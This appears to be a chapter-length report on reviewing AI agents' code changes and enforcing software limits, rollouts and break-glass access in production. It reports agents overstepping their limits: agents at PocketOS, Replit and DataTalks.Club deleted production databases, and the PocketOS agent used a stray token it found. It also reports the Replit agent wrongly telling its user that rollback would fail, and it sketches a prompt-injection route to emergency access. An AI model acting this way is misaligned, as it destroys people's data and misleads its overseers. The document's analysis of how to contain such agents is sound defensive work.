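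Experienced reviewers often look harder at code with a confusing name or a clumsy loop, because untidiness suggests that the author was unsure of something. An agent's code may be tidy even where it is wrong. Agarwal and colleagues quote practitioners who say that polished code lowers their guard.

Reviewers report doing the opposite. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked the same 239 people matched questions about code from people and from AI. Nearly 65% had less initial trust in the AI's code. Asked what would usually convince them that they had checked a change enough, they answered differently for the two:

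- For a person's code, 41.0% chose tests that covered the risky behavior, and 28.5% chose their own reasoning through the critical cases.
- For an AI's code, only 23.8% chose tests, and 55.2% chose their own reasoning.

The shift away from tests makes sense if the agent also wrote the tests. An agent that wrongly assumes the warehouse is open on Sundays may write a test that checks for a Sunday delivery. The test will pass even though the code is wrong, because both contain the same mistake.

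Respondents were also less willing to accept uncertainty in an AI's code than in a person's. If part of a change was probably fine but they had no time to verify it, 19.4% would block the change if a person wrote it, and 43.9% would block it if an AI did. The share who would approve the change and note the uncertainty was 19.8% for a person's code and 5.5% for an AI's.

These answers are sensible, but people don't always review the way they say they do. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Singh and others in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed code revision. Telling them that an AI wrote the revision had no clear effect on their decisions. Greater complexity made them more likely to accept incorrect revisions.

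Reasoning through every critical case also takes time. At 12.8 minutes a review, a skeptical reviewer may have to either block the request or trust the tests.

### Amazon's retail outages

In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had several outages in about a week. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* reports that on March 2, customers saw the wrong delivery times and Amazon lost about 120,000 orders. On March 5, shoppers couldn't check out or see prices for six hours, and Amazon reportedly lost 6.3 million orders.

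The Financial Times then reported on an internal briefing that described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" (widespread damage) and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, reportedly wrote in an email that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes (Rogelberg, 2026, *'Proceed with caution'*). Some outlets treated this as settled, including The Decoder in *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*.

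In a public statement, Amazon called reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools false. It said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than they should have.

Roytburg (2026) gives one reason to doubt this account in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*. The Financial Times saw two versions of a document prepared for a meeting about the outages, and reported that the first named AI-assisted changes as a factor while the second left them out. The deletion could have been a cover-up or the correction of a mistake.

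The two accounts may be partly compatible. Several outlets described a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 critical retail systems, with extra approvals, more documentation and automated checks. According to Canadian Occupational Safety, the reset covers critical changes whether or not an AI helped write them. Amazon could therefore be right that it has no special rule for AI, even if many engineers needed more approvals that spring.

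A rule like the reported one would be hard for a team that relies heavily on agents to follow. If two of the eight reviewers in the earlier example are senior, together they can carefully review eight changes a day. If all 75 submissions need their approval, they have 3.2 minutes for each. A senior engineer from another part of the company would also lack the local knowledge that makes peer review useful, and relying on one for approval would have some of the drawbacks of an approval board.

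The rule might not have prevented the one incident that Amazon connects to AI, either. A reviewer sees the engineer's change but not necessarily the wiki page it was based on, and may well believe the same outdated page. Engineers could make such mistakes easier to catch by citing the sources of important facts in the pull request. Somebody also has to correct the wiki, or the tool may give the next engineer the same advice.

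### Making better use of reviewers' time

#### Smaller changes and limits on open requests

Half of Rahman and colleagues' respondents said they put off reviewing very large AI-written requests that the author hadn't divided into sensible parts. A small change is easier to understand, and if it fails, the team has less to undo. A team can tell an agent to divide its work, for example by reorganizing the code in one request without changing what it does, then adding the new behavior in a second.

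Dividing a change increases the number of review requests without reducing the total number of lines to read. It can also hide a problem that appears only when the parts are combined, just as commands that are harmless individually can together cause a leak. Each part should therefore make sense by itself, and at least one reviewer should see how the parts fit together.

Some teams may also need to limit how many requests can be open at once. If reviewers handle 32 requests a day in order of arrival and the limit is 64, a new request waits about two days at most. Without a limit, the wait keeps growing as long as requests arrive faster than reviewers can handle them. When asked which one guideline they would change, 17.5% of respondents proposed controlling the volume of AI-written requests, for example by capping the number from each contributor or requiring contributors to discuss the idea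 first.

A limit doesn't give reviewers more time, so the team in the earlier example still has to drop or postpone 43 changes a day, some of which were probably not worth making. But the people running the agents now have to decide which changes are worth submitting, and they can judge that better than a reviewer at the end of a long queue.

#### Deeper review for riskier changes

A correction to a help page needs less review than a change to the payment system. According to the practitioners in Agarwal and colleagues' sample, requiring a person to approve every change adds delay, while requiring approval only for risky changes lets most work move quickly. The second approach saves time only if the team can tell which changes are risky.

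Meta has published results from a model that tries to predict this. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* describes how the company trained it on past changes that had caused severe incidents. If the company held back a random 10% of changes, it would expect to catch 10% of the harmful ones. The basic statistical model did better:

| Changes held back, riskiest first | Harmful changes among them |
|---|---|
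| 5% | 18.7% |
| 10% | 27.9% |
| 50% | 84.6% |

A version based on a large language model found about one and a half times as many of the harmful changes at the 10% level, or roughly 42% of the total.

If the team with 75 requests a day had a model as good as Meta's basic one, reviewing the riskiest 10% would take less than four of the 16 available hours but would miss more than 70% of the harmful changes. Reviewing the riskiest half would catch about 85% of them but take nearly 19 hours, so the reviewers would have to work slightly faster or review a somewhat smaller share.

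Those figures also count every harmful change the model selects as caught, whether or not a reviewer would have found the fault. If reviewers noticed half of the faults put in front of them, reviewing the riskiest half of changes would stop only about 42% of the harmful ones.

A model trained on people's past mistakes may also be worse at ranking the risk of an agent's changes. The team can check this by sending a few randomly chosen requests that the model rated low-risk for full review every day. If reviewers find no serious faults in 300 of these requests, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1% on the rate of serious faults that reviewers can detect. If they find several, the team needs to change the threshold or retrain the model.

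A team can also start without a model by sorting changes by the system they affect. Amazon's reported reset did roughly this with its 335 critical systems. A third of the respondents who proposed a guideline to Rahman and colleagues wanted the required evidence to depend on the kind of change. A database change might need a trial run and a rollback plan, while a web page change might need only a screenshot.

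#### AI review as a first pass

An AI reviewer can read every proposed change within minutes and point out likely errors before a person opens it. The author, or the agent that wrote the code, can then fix the obvious ones. A few of Rahman and colleagues' respondents already use AI this way so they can concentrate on design and risk.

If the first pass cut a person's review from 30 minutes to 20, the team of eight could handle 48 changes a day, which is 50% more than before but still well short of 75. The saving also depends on how many of the AI's comments are worth reading, because two false alarms that take five minutes each to dismiss would cancel it.

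Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026) report in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* that many comments from an earlier generation of AI review tools were not very useful. They studied agents' pull requests on GitHub that had received comments but no formal approval or rejection. Projects merged 45.2% of those with only AI reviewers and 68.4% of those with only human reviewers. In 59 of 98 AI-only requests that projects closed without merging, at most 30% of the review comments concerned significant problems.

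The difference in merge rates is weak evidence against AI reviewers. Projects may leave requests they don't care about to the AI, and a good reviewer ought to stop some changes. The comparison also includes only 281 requests reviewed by AI alone, and some of the tools were security scanners not meant to judge a whole change. The researchers identified significant problems partly by searching for keywords, which could miss useful comments in plain language. It is safest for a team to measure how often its own AI reviewer is right before relying on it.

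An AI reviewer may also share the author's blind spots if both use the same model. And a human reviewer who has just read "no issues found" may look less carefully, just as an engineer watching a trainee's screen can adopt the trainee's theory. For the riskiest changes, the person could read the code before opening the AI's comments. This gives up some of the time saved, but the reviewer has a chance to notice what the AI missed. It also leaves a person's approval on the request, which matters if the organization's separation-of-duties rules don't count an AI's approval.

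## Limits that software places on every operator

Reviewers miss some faults, and a command typed into a live system may have no reviewer. Software can enforce limits that don't depend on anyone's attention. After its 2017 outage, for example, AWS changed its server-removal tool to stop it from reducing capacity below a set minimum. That limit applies equally to a new engineer, a tired expert and an AI agent.

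### Zero Touch Prod

Czapiński and Wolafka (2019), in *Zero Touch Prod*, explain how Google, where both worked on site reliability, turned this idea into a general rule. A change can reach production in only three ways:

- Automation makes the change, with no person involved.
- A person requests the change, and software checks it before it takes effect.
- A person uses an emergency route that Google records and audits.

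Google describes this as a goal, and some of its services are closer to it than others.

The rule is meant to prevent ordinary mistakes. An engineer trying to shut down a service in a group of machines with no customer traffic might mistype the group's name, paste the wrong command or type in the wrong window. A quick script meant to reboot a few servers and delete old data might run on every machine because it contains a wildcard (a symbol that matches many names at once).

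Czapiński and Wolafka argue that such slips become almost inevitable as a company grows. Suppose each engineer with dangerous access has a 0.1% chance of making a mistake that causes a major outage. For a team of 14, the chance of at least one such outage is 1 − 0.999¹⁴, or about 1.4%. A company with 100 such teams has 1,400 engineers, and the chance rises to about 75%. Training that halved each person's risk would lower the company's chance only to about 50%.

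The calculation assumes that people make mistakes independently. Copies of one agent share faults, so with 1,400 copies the chance of at least one outage could be lower than 75%, but hundreds of them may make the same mistake at about the same time.

Google's staff examined a sample of past outage reports to estimate what the rule was worth. They concluded that Zero Touch Prod could have prevented or reduced about 13% of the outages they considered in scope, and that the savings were well above the cost of adopting it. This is the company's own estimate, and it is easier to see in hindsight how a rule would have stopped an outage.

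An agent is a program, but its changes fit better on the second route, where software checks each request, than under automation. Czapiński and Wolafka favor automation because engineers have to fix a mistake in it only once, whereas new people keep joining a team and repeating old mistakes. That reasoning holds for a fixed script, but an agent composes new commands for each job, so correcting one doesn't guarantee that the next will be right. Papapanagiotou and colleagues similarly want Google's tools to be unable to take down production on their own, whoever is calling them.

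### One command through a safe proxy

Most of Google's checking in advance happens in safe proxies, which run commands on an operator's behalf. Suppose an engineer wants to stop a program running on Borg, the system that manages programs across Google's machines. The engineer types the usual command, "borg kill", with a few words in front that send it to the proxy instead. Google describes what follows:

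1. The proxy identifies the engineer and logs the request.
2. It looks up the rule for that tool. In Google's example, members of an administrators' group can run any Borg command if a lead administrator approves it.
3. If the rule includes a rate limit, such as a maximum number of restarts in a given time, the proxy checks that too.
4. Because the command is risky, the proxy waits for a lead administrator to approve it. Harmless commands, such as listing how much memory a program is using, can skip this step.
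5. The proxy runs the command with the engineer's authority, not its own, and returns the result.
6. The log keeps a record of the request and the checks.

Google also configured its servers to accept administrative connections only from the proxy, except in emergencies. Otherwise, an engineer or an AI agent could bypass the proxy whenever it was inconvenient.

The rule in Google's example is rather loose, since it covers every Borg command with any settings. If the engineer types the wrong program's name, the lead administrator has to notice. A separate system of safety checks can catch the error without relying on anyone's attention. Critical tools query it before they change anything, and it can block a command to stop a service that still has customer traffic. It can also prevent several tools from rebooting a large part of the company's machines at once, even though each request looks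 reasonable by itself.

When a team knows in advance which operations it needs, Google prefers an even narrower tool that offers only those. In an example from Google Cloud, an AI agent responds to an incident by recommending a ready-made procedure for restarting a program and filling in the details from the alert, and the engineer approves it. An agent restricted to such procedures might restart the wrong program, but it can't use a restart procedure to delete anything.

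For agents, Papapanagiotou and colleagues also require every tool to support a dry run, which predicts an action's effects without carrying it out. A dry run could show a reviewer that "restart 3 servers" would actually restart 3,000, which the text of the command would not reveal.

### Gradual rollout

New code can pass every check and still fail in production. A gradual rollout limits the harm by extending the canary deployment into a series of stages. *Automating safe, hands-off deployments* (2020), by the engineer Clare Liguori, describes a typical schedule. AWS (2021) later submitted the paper to the US standards agency NIST. AWS divides its service into regions around the world, and each region into availability zones, which are separate sites that shouldn't fail together.

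| Stage | Where the new version runs | Minimum wait afterward |
|---|---|---|
| One box | One machine, or a small share of requests | 1 hour |
| Wave 1 | One quiet region, a zone at a time | 12 hours |
| Wave 2 | One busy region, a zone at a time | 2 to 4 hours |
| Wave 3 | Three regions | 2 to 4 hours |
| Wave 4 | Up to 12 regions | 2 to 4 hours |
| Wave 5 | The remaining regions | 2 to 4 hours |

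Every wave starts with its own one-box stage, so a change takes four or five business days to reach all regions. Usually nobody watches the rollout. If error rates or delays rise too far, the pipeline automatically restores the old version, often before the on-call engineer has responded to the alarm.

The first stage needs its own alarm. Suppose the new version fails on 20% of requests and the one box receives 10% of a region's traffic. Only 2% of the region's requests fail, which may be too few to set off the regional alarm. The pipeline therefore also tracks the failure rate on the one box, where the full 20% is visible.

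An hour's wait is a weak test if hardly anyone uses the service in that time, so the pipeline can also wait for a minimum number of requests, such as 100 of a particular kind. If all 100 succeed, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3% on the failure rate. That is enough to catch a badly broken version but not a rare fault, which is one reason the later waits are longer.

Some teams install a new version on 5% of machines at a time but restore the old one on 33% at a time. The higher limit for restoring is sensible because a slow repair would prolong the damage. For urgent changes, such as security fixes, AWS can shorten the waits if its most senior engineers examine the change closely.

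A pipeline handles an agent's approved change exactly as it handles a person's, but the number of changes agents produce can still cause problems. If one group of changes has to finish the 12-hour wait before the next group starts it, at most two groups get through each day. A team that approves 32 changes a day for one service would have to send them in groups of about 16. If the pipeline reversed a group, engineers would have about 16 possible causes to investigate.

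Gradual rollout also does little to protect shared data. The one box may serve only a tenth of a region's customers, but it usually connects to the same database as the other machines. A faulty version on that box could delete everyone's records before the pipeline rolled it back.

### The arithmetic of speed

A simple formula shows why limits on the rate of change matter so much for agents:

damage before a stop = actions per second × seconds until someone intervenes × damage per action

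Suppose an agent wrongly deletes ten customer records a second, and an engineer takes five minutes to notice and stop it. The agent will have deleted 3,000 records. If the engineer had reacted twice as fast, it would still have deleted 1,500. If the system capped deletions at one a minute, the agent would delete only five records in the original five minutes, even if neither the agent nor the engineer improved.

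Real agents can be much faster than this example. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports a developer's September 2026 claim that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project. That is about 468 files a second, so someone who stopped the agent after ten seconds would have lost nearly 4,700.

A cap also has to count the right thing. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* traces the accident to junctions, which look like ordinary folders but link to folders elsewhere. One command to delete a folder and its contents can remove thousands of files, so a limit on the number of files deleted would have made a difference, while a limit of one command a minute might not have.

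#### Many agents, one limit

A cap on deletions has to apply to all copies of an agent together, because 100 copies that can each delete one record a minute can delete 500 records in five minutes.

*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulated this problem with purchasing agents. Each agent had a rate limit and could spend at most $50,000 per order, while the company could tolerate losing $250,000 in a day. A sudden price rise then gave all the agents a reason to buy at once. Every order obeyed the individual limits. With ten agents, the company stayed within its tolerance. With 50, its exposure to loss averaged 2.4 times the tolerance, and with 1,000 it reached 48 times, or $12 million.

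A circuit breaker, which halts all the agents once losses reach a threshold, did better but acted only after the money was lost. Losses ended slightly above the tolerance when the breaker measured them instantly, and at 2.2 times the tolerance when the figures arrived late. Mohammadi's alternative is a shared budget. Before each order goes through, the system sets aside a cautious estimate of the money the company couldn't recover, and it refuses the order if the group's total would be too high. This kept every run within the tolerance, but the company lost business because the system let through only 14% of the purchases in the rush. The method also works only if someone estimates the losses correctly, which Mohammadi considers the main unsolved problem.

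#### One action is enough

The formula is most useful when damage comes in many small pieces. If a single action deletes the whole database, "damage per action" is already the total loss, and the other two terms hardly matter. A cap of one deletion a minute gives people time to intervene before a second deletion, but it lets the first through immediately, and here the first does all the damage.

### PocketOS

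On April 24, 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car-rental businesses. The company's founder, Crane, published an account the next day, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

The agent was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment when it found that two credentials didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume (a virtual disk) at Railway, the cloud company that hosted PocketOS's systems. It needed a token to do that, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses, and didn't know that the token could also delete volumes.

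The agent sent one request to Railway's API, the interface programs use to give the service commands. Railway deleted the volume that held the production database, along with the backups stored with it, without asking for confirmation. By Crane's account, it all took nine seconds.

The newest backup PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental offices had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the offices reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

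When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked. Such explanations aren't reliable, but this one fits the facts. A dry run that listed the volume and the services using it could have exposed the wrong guess.

#### What PocketOS got back

Crane wrote before anyone knew whether Railway could recover the data, then posted on April 27 that Railway had recovered it. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the customer got all of it back. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) also says the data appears to have been fully restored.

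Some later coverage, including Chandler (2026), *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, repeats Crane's early statement that PocketOS had to rely on the three-month-old backup and had significant gaps. But the same article quotes a Railway employee who says the company restored the data. The old backup seems to have been a stopgap for the weekend. PocketOS and its customers lost about three days of normal business, but they apparently didn't permanently lose any data.

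#### Which limit would have stopped it

Whether a narrower token would have protected production depends on how it was limited. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens had no such limits, but Abdelwahab lists kinds that work only for one workspace, project or environment. The PocketOS token covered the whole account, and Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's setup process made this the easiest choice. A token limited to staging would have protected production. However, Crane needed the token to manage web addresses, and if those belonged to the live site, the token would have needed access to production, which presumably would still have let the agent delete the production volume. A token that could only change web addresses would have prevented the agent from deleting a volume in any environment.

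Delayed deletion would have let a person undo the agent's mistake. Railway already delayed deletions made through its website. Abdelwahab explains in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway* that the system checked that the user was an administrator, emailed the other administrators, and waited 48 hours before destroying the volume. Anyone with the right access could cancel in the meantime. The older API route that the agent used skipped the wait. Crane was contacting Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion, so 48 hours would have been more than enough time to cancel it.

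With separate backups, PocketOS would still have had an outage, but it could have restored recent data itself that afternoon. A backup on the same volume protects against a bad edit to the database but not against losing the volume. Railway kept disaster backups at another site, and Abdelwahab says the deletion had only made PocketOS's own backups look unavailable, but PocketOS couldn't use either that Saturday.

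Confirmation is the least certain of the four. If the API had only required the volume's name again, the agent could have supplied it. Crane therefore asks for confirmation that an agent can't complete, such as a text message to a person. People approve too many routine prompts without reading them, but a message about deleting a production database should be rare enough to get their attention.

Delayed deletion was probably the most valuable limit here, because it would have worked even though nobody knew what the token could do. Its main cost is two more days of storage. After the incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to API deletions and also delayed the deletion of backups.

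These four limits all sit on the cloud company's side. A customer can also close off the route that the agent took. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes a design in which an agent has no network connection except to its language model and to a gateway, which checks every action much as Google's proxy does. A token found in a stray file would be useless there, because the agent couldn't send Railway a request. The gateway is strictest for the actions that can do the most harm:

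| Action | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Propose a change | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, but a person merges it |
| Make a change | Automatic | Automatic, with notice to staff | Needs approval |
| Delete | Needs approval | Needs approval | Refused |

Each approval covers one exact command and expires, so an agent that gets permission to delete a test file can't use that permission for anything else.

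### Replit's code freeze

In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change production. Fortune reported that the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, who was testing the agent, had told it not to make changes without permission. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

The agent then told Lemkin that the rollback feature wouldn't work, but he tried it anyway and recovered the data. He could easily have believed the agent and given up, so a team needs a way to check what it can recover without relying on the operator that caused the damage.

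Lemkin's freeze existed only as an instruction. PocketOS also relied on an instruction, which prohibited its agent from running destructive git commands unless the user asked for them. Crane concluded that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing". By contrast, Google's system of safety checks can enforce a freeze across production by refusing changes, and AWS's pipelines automatically stop new deployments while a serious alarm is active.

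*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) explains that the damage an agent can do depends on the credentials, files and network connections it can access, and that a warning in its prompt does not remove that access.

After the incident, Replit began automatically separating development databases from production ones. An agent working on a test copy would then be unable to delete live data, even if it ignored the freeze.

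Alexey Grigorev, who runs the education site DataTalks.Club, came to a similar conclusion after a Claude Code agent deleted the site's production database. According to Chandler, AWS restored the data within 24 hours. Grigorev then added backups in more places, daily restore tests, and deletion protection, a setting that makes the cloud service refuse to delete a database. None of these measures changed the agent, though deletion protection works only if the agent can't switch it off.

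Other victims may be unable to recover their data. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that wiped months of work from a server, reportedly with no usable backup.

### What the limits cost

Software limits arguably carry over to agents better than any other practice for newcomers. They don't depend on the operator's experience, a supervisor who stays alert for 300 prompts, or the threat of punishment. An agent's speed only means that it reaches the limit sooner. But the evidence is mostly Google's estimate of 13%, one simulation, and a handful of accidents in which the missing limit is obvious in hindsight. No experiment has compared accident rates among agents with and without such limits.

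Someone also has to build and maintain the tools. A set of narrow tools can do only what engineers have written into it, while a general command line can do nearly anything on the first day. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026) nonetheless argues for building many high-level actions that software can check and reverse, instead of widening access to the command line. A small company like PocketOS is unlikely to build dozens of these itself, so it depends heavily on the defaults that cloud companies choose.

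The tools can fail or contain mistakes. Google warns that its proxy is a single point of failure, and that a badly written rule can allow too much. The company runs several copies of the proxy and gives teams templates for the rules. Automated tests can also check that the rules give the expected answer for a particular command.

Limits also block legitimate work. At one deletion a minute, an agent with a good reason to remove 3,000 obsolete records would need 50 hours. A team could instead let it mark all 3,000 for deletion at once and destroy them two days later, which is faster and probably safer. But some actions, such as sending a payment to a fraudster, have no reversible version. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes the aim as finding the tightest containment in which the agent can still do its job, and that will differ from job to job.

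An agent may also respond to a refusal by looking for another way in, as the PocketOS agent did when it searched for a token. A narrow tool therefore limits an agent only if the agent has no other way in. Abdelwahab recommends Railway's connection for AI tools, which offers a fixed set of operations, and says this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. That claim is too strong if the agent can also run ordinary commands and read files that contain other tokens.

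The hardest cases are tasks nobody foresaw. Some Google teams can't predict which commands they will need to diagnose a strange fault. For them, the proxy accepts any command, but someone else has to approve whatever their playbooks don't cover. This brings back the human judgment that the limits were meant to replace, though for far fewer commands. Much of an agent's appeal is that it can handle unfamiliar problems, so a company that confines it to a dozen safe operations loses part of that benefit. The proxy itself can also break, and the engineers repairing it then need an emergency route around it.

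## Break-glass access in emergencies

Suppose a faulty update makes a company's permission system refuse everyone, including the engineers who could reverse the update. Barrett and colleagues recommend building a way to bypass the system in such cases. *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009) makes a similar argument about hospitals, where care is too unpredictable for strict rules and staff may need a patient's record that they can't normally open.

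### From the emergency to the review

In the 3 a.m. example, the on-call engineer would break the glass roughly like this:

1. The engineer declares an emergency, for example by opening an incident ticket that also alerts colleagues.
2. The engineer gives a reason, such as "all requests refused since the 2:50 update", and links it to the ticket.
3. A mechanism that doesn't depend on the broken permission system gives the engineer wider permissions for a limited time.
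4. A log records each command, who ran it and when.
5. A colleague later reads the log and asks whether the emergency was real, whether the engineer did anything unrelated to it, and whether a safer tool could have done the job.

Barrett and colleagues advise companies to restrict break-glass access to the team responsible for keeping the service running, and to monitor every use. The team should also test it regularly, so that problems such as an expired emergency password are found before an outage. For cases where the checks on users and devices have failed, Barrett and colleagues recommend allowing access only from "panic rooms", which have extra physical security.

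The log is less useful if the emergency route lets the engineer type any command, because reviewers learn little about what someone did from an entry showing that they opened a session. A knowledgeable insider can also evade many recording tools. For an emergency rollback, a company could instead route the engineer through a closely monitored machine that connects only to the affected servers and has no internet access. A colleague could also approve each command.

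Google doesn't let anyone access its most security-critical services alone, even in an emergency. Another authorized person has to approve the access, and a security team audits every grant afterwards. Waiting for approval may prolong an outage, but it stops a panicking engineer, or an attacker with a single stolen login, from acting alone.

During a lockout, the system for requesting approval may be down, so one person can log in to a machine directly without approval. Google keeps the keys for this offline, on tamper-resistant hardware, and logs a full transcript of the session. An intruder who had taken over every online account would still need that hardware to log in this way.

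### Why the checking comes afterwards

Most limits on production access are meant to prevent bad actions. Break-glass access lets people bypass them in an emergency, because nobody can list every emergency in advance, and wrongly refusing a request could prolong an outage or endanger a patient. The control works only if emergencies are rare enough for someone to examine each one, and if people expect consequences when they can't justify what they did.

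At Google, an engineer's own team usually reviews their use of emergency access, and might go through the past week's uses at its regular meeting. Teammates know what the job requires, so they are likely to notice a colleague who keeps opening something unrelated to it. A central team looks for intruders who move from one team's systems to another's. Reviewers can also learn which tools are missing, because a task that repeatedly needs emergency access should probably have a safer route. Barrett and colleagues warn that without a strong culture of auditing, reviewers can start approving uses without scrutiny and engineers can come to use emergency access routinely.

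Some evidence suggests that people behave better when they know someone is checking. Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022), in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access*, followed 444 employees of a large medical center who had opened patients' records without permission. The center emailed about half of them a warning that night and initially said nothing to the rest. Over the seven-month trial, 2% of the warned employees did it again, compared with 40% of the others.

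The difference is very large, but the study covers only one center, and one author works for Protenus, which sells software for monitoring access to health records. The study also looked at snooping rather than emergency overrides. Still, the center's software flagged everyone in the study, and the log did little to deter employees who never heard about it.

### What hospital logs show

Hospitals have used emergency overrides for years. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) examined the logs of a hospital's patient-record system and found the overrides "too frequent and widespread to be considered exceptions". The log was so large, and so many of the reasons staff gave were standard or uninformative, that nobody could realistically check it for misuse.

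*Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a study in Norway in which staff had used self-authorization, a form of override, to open about half of roughly 100,000 patient records. About 45% of the system's users had done so. A simulation in *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems* suggests that a large hospital couldn't audit all such overrides, and that checking even a few percent would take a great deal of work.

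#### The reasons people give

Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues (2013), in *Log analysis of human computer interactions regarding Break The Glass accesses*, studied a hospital in Porto, Portugal, where the law lets only certain specialists see genetic reports. From May 2009, anyone else who tried to open one saw a warning about the law and the possible consequences, and had to give a reason to continue. By the end of 2012, people outside the authorized group had made 5,608 of the 6,175 attempts, or 91%. They gave up after the warning 45% of the time and went ahead the other 55%, giving these reasons:

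| Reason for the override | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| "I have urgency to see this report" | 1,229 | 40% |
| "I belong or should belong to the authorised group" | 834 | 27% |
| A reason in the person's own words | 1,008 | 33% |

Some people seem to have given the same answer out of habit. One of the three heaviest users claimed urgency in 134 of 137 overrides, and another claimed to belong to the authorized group in all 131 of theirs. Both could have been telling the truth each time, but a reviewer would learn almost nothing from answers that rarely or never change.

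In just over half of the reasons that people wrote themselves, they said they were the patient's doctor and had ordered the test. Doctors have a legitimate reason to read results they requested, so many of these overrides probably happened because the hospital had defined the authorized group too narrowly. Frequent break-glass use in an engineering team could similarly mean that the ordinary roles don't give people the access their work requires.

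#### Rare use can still be wrong

Australia's national health-record system, My Health Record, had the opposite problem. Patients can restrict who sees their record, and health workers can override the restriction when there is a serious threat to someone's health or safety. Health workers used the override 205 times in March 2019, about 0.1% of all accesses, according to ANAO, the national audit office. That was up from 80 in July 2018, although the system had since begun to include everyone who didn't opt out. The patient had set a restriction in only 8.2% of cases.

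The agency that runs the system asked for an explanation each time. Some organizations never replied, and some replies indicated possible breaches of the law. At the time of the audit, the agency had not reported any of these cases to the privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC).

The regulator later surveyed 300 clinics and pharmacies that, according to the central log, had used the override in 2022. OAIC's *Handling of personal information emergency access in the My Health Record system* reports that 65% of those that answered a question about using it said they hadn't. Fewer than 13% reviewed their access logs. Of the 89 organizations with a policy of recording each use, almost half kept no such records. The central log was complete, but most of the organizations apparently weren't looking at it.

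Reviewers' work would be easier if staff gave reasons that software could check. At Google, staff can attach a ticket or case number to an access. If a support worker opens a customer's payment details, software can then check that the details belong to the customer in the case. Dekker's *Flexible Access Control for Dynamic Collaborative Environments* goes further and proposes letting people act first and later submit justifications that a machine can check. But software can more easily confirm that a ticket exists and concerns the right server than judge whether the emergency was serious.

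The hospital studies are about reading records, not changing live systems, and hospital staff presumably face more emergencies than most engineers. Google reports that emergency grants for its most sensitive roles are exceedingly rare, though it gives no numbers. Its safe proxies and narrow tools help explain why these grants are rare.

### Should an agent ever hold emergency access?

The best argument for giving an agent emergency access is the damage done while waiting for an engineer. Amazon reportedly lost about 17,500 orders a minute during its six-hour retail outage in March 2026. If an on-call engineer needed ten minutes to wake up, log in and understand the problem, an agent that could make the right repair immediately would have saved about 175,000 orders.

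An agent's emergency session may also be easier to audit than a person's. Its commands pass through a program that can record them and their results exactly, and other software can start checking the record within seconds.

However, having to give a reason restrains an agent less than it restrains a person. A person with a weak case may hesitate to write one down, as perhaps some of the people in Porto did. A language model can write a fluent justification for almost any request, and it may mistake a failed test for an emergency. Asking for a ticket number doesn't help if the agent can open the ticket itself. Evidence of an emergency has to come from a person or from an alarm that the agent can't trigger or edit.

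An attacker could also invent the emergency. They might plant an instruction in a log, telling the agent that customer data is at risk and that it must use break-glass access to run a certain command. An agent that believed this would be acting on the attacker's story with wider permissions than usual.

An agent may also ask for emergency access much more often than a person would, because agents tend to look for another way when something blocks them, and the emergency route is an obvious one. If a company's agents handle 1,000 jobs a day and declare an emergency in 1% of them, reviewers have ten cases a day. At 20 minutes each, those take more than three hours, and the team would soon be in the same position as the Norwegian hospital.

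An agent also doesn't worry about a review the way an employee does. The warning email in Jiang and colleagues' study presumably worked because people had jobs and reputations to lose. A team can put a similar warning in an agent's instructions, but it is only another instruction, which the agent may not follow. Reviewers can still use the log to find mistakes and withdraw permissions, but only after the damage is done.

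#### When waiting costs more than a mistake

A simple calculation shows when speed is worth the risk. Suppose that waiting for a person adds *w* minutes to an outage. If the agent acts alone and is right, the company saves those minutes. If the agent is wrong, which happens with probability *q*, the company still has to wait for a person and then spend another *L* minutes undoing the agent's mistake. The agent's expected delay is *q*(*w* + *L*), so letting it act alone shortens the average outage only if

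*q* < *w* / (*w* + *L*)

If the wait is ten minutes and a mistake takes ten hours to undo, *q* has to be below 10/610, or about 1.6%. To show that, by the rule of three, the team would need about 183 varied rehearsals without a failure. If the mistake takes only ten minutes to undo, the agent can be wrong almost half the time and still shorten the average outage.

The calculation slightly favors people because it assumes the engineer never makes a mistake. It also treats all harm as lost time, so it can't justify an action that might permanently destroy data. For most companies, the calculation supports letting an agent take a few easily reversible actions alone, but not giving it general emergency access.

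### Narrower emergency powers

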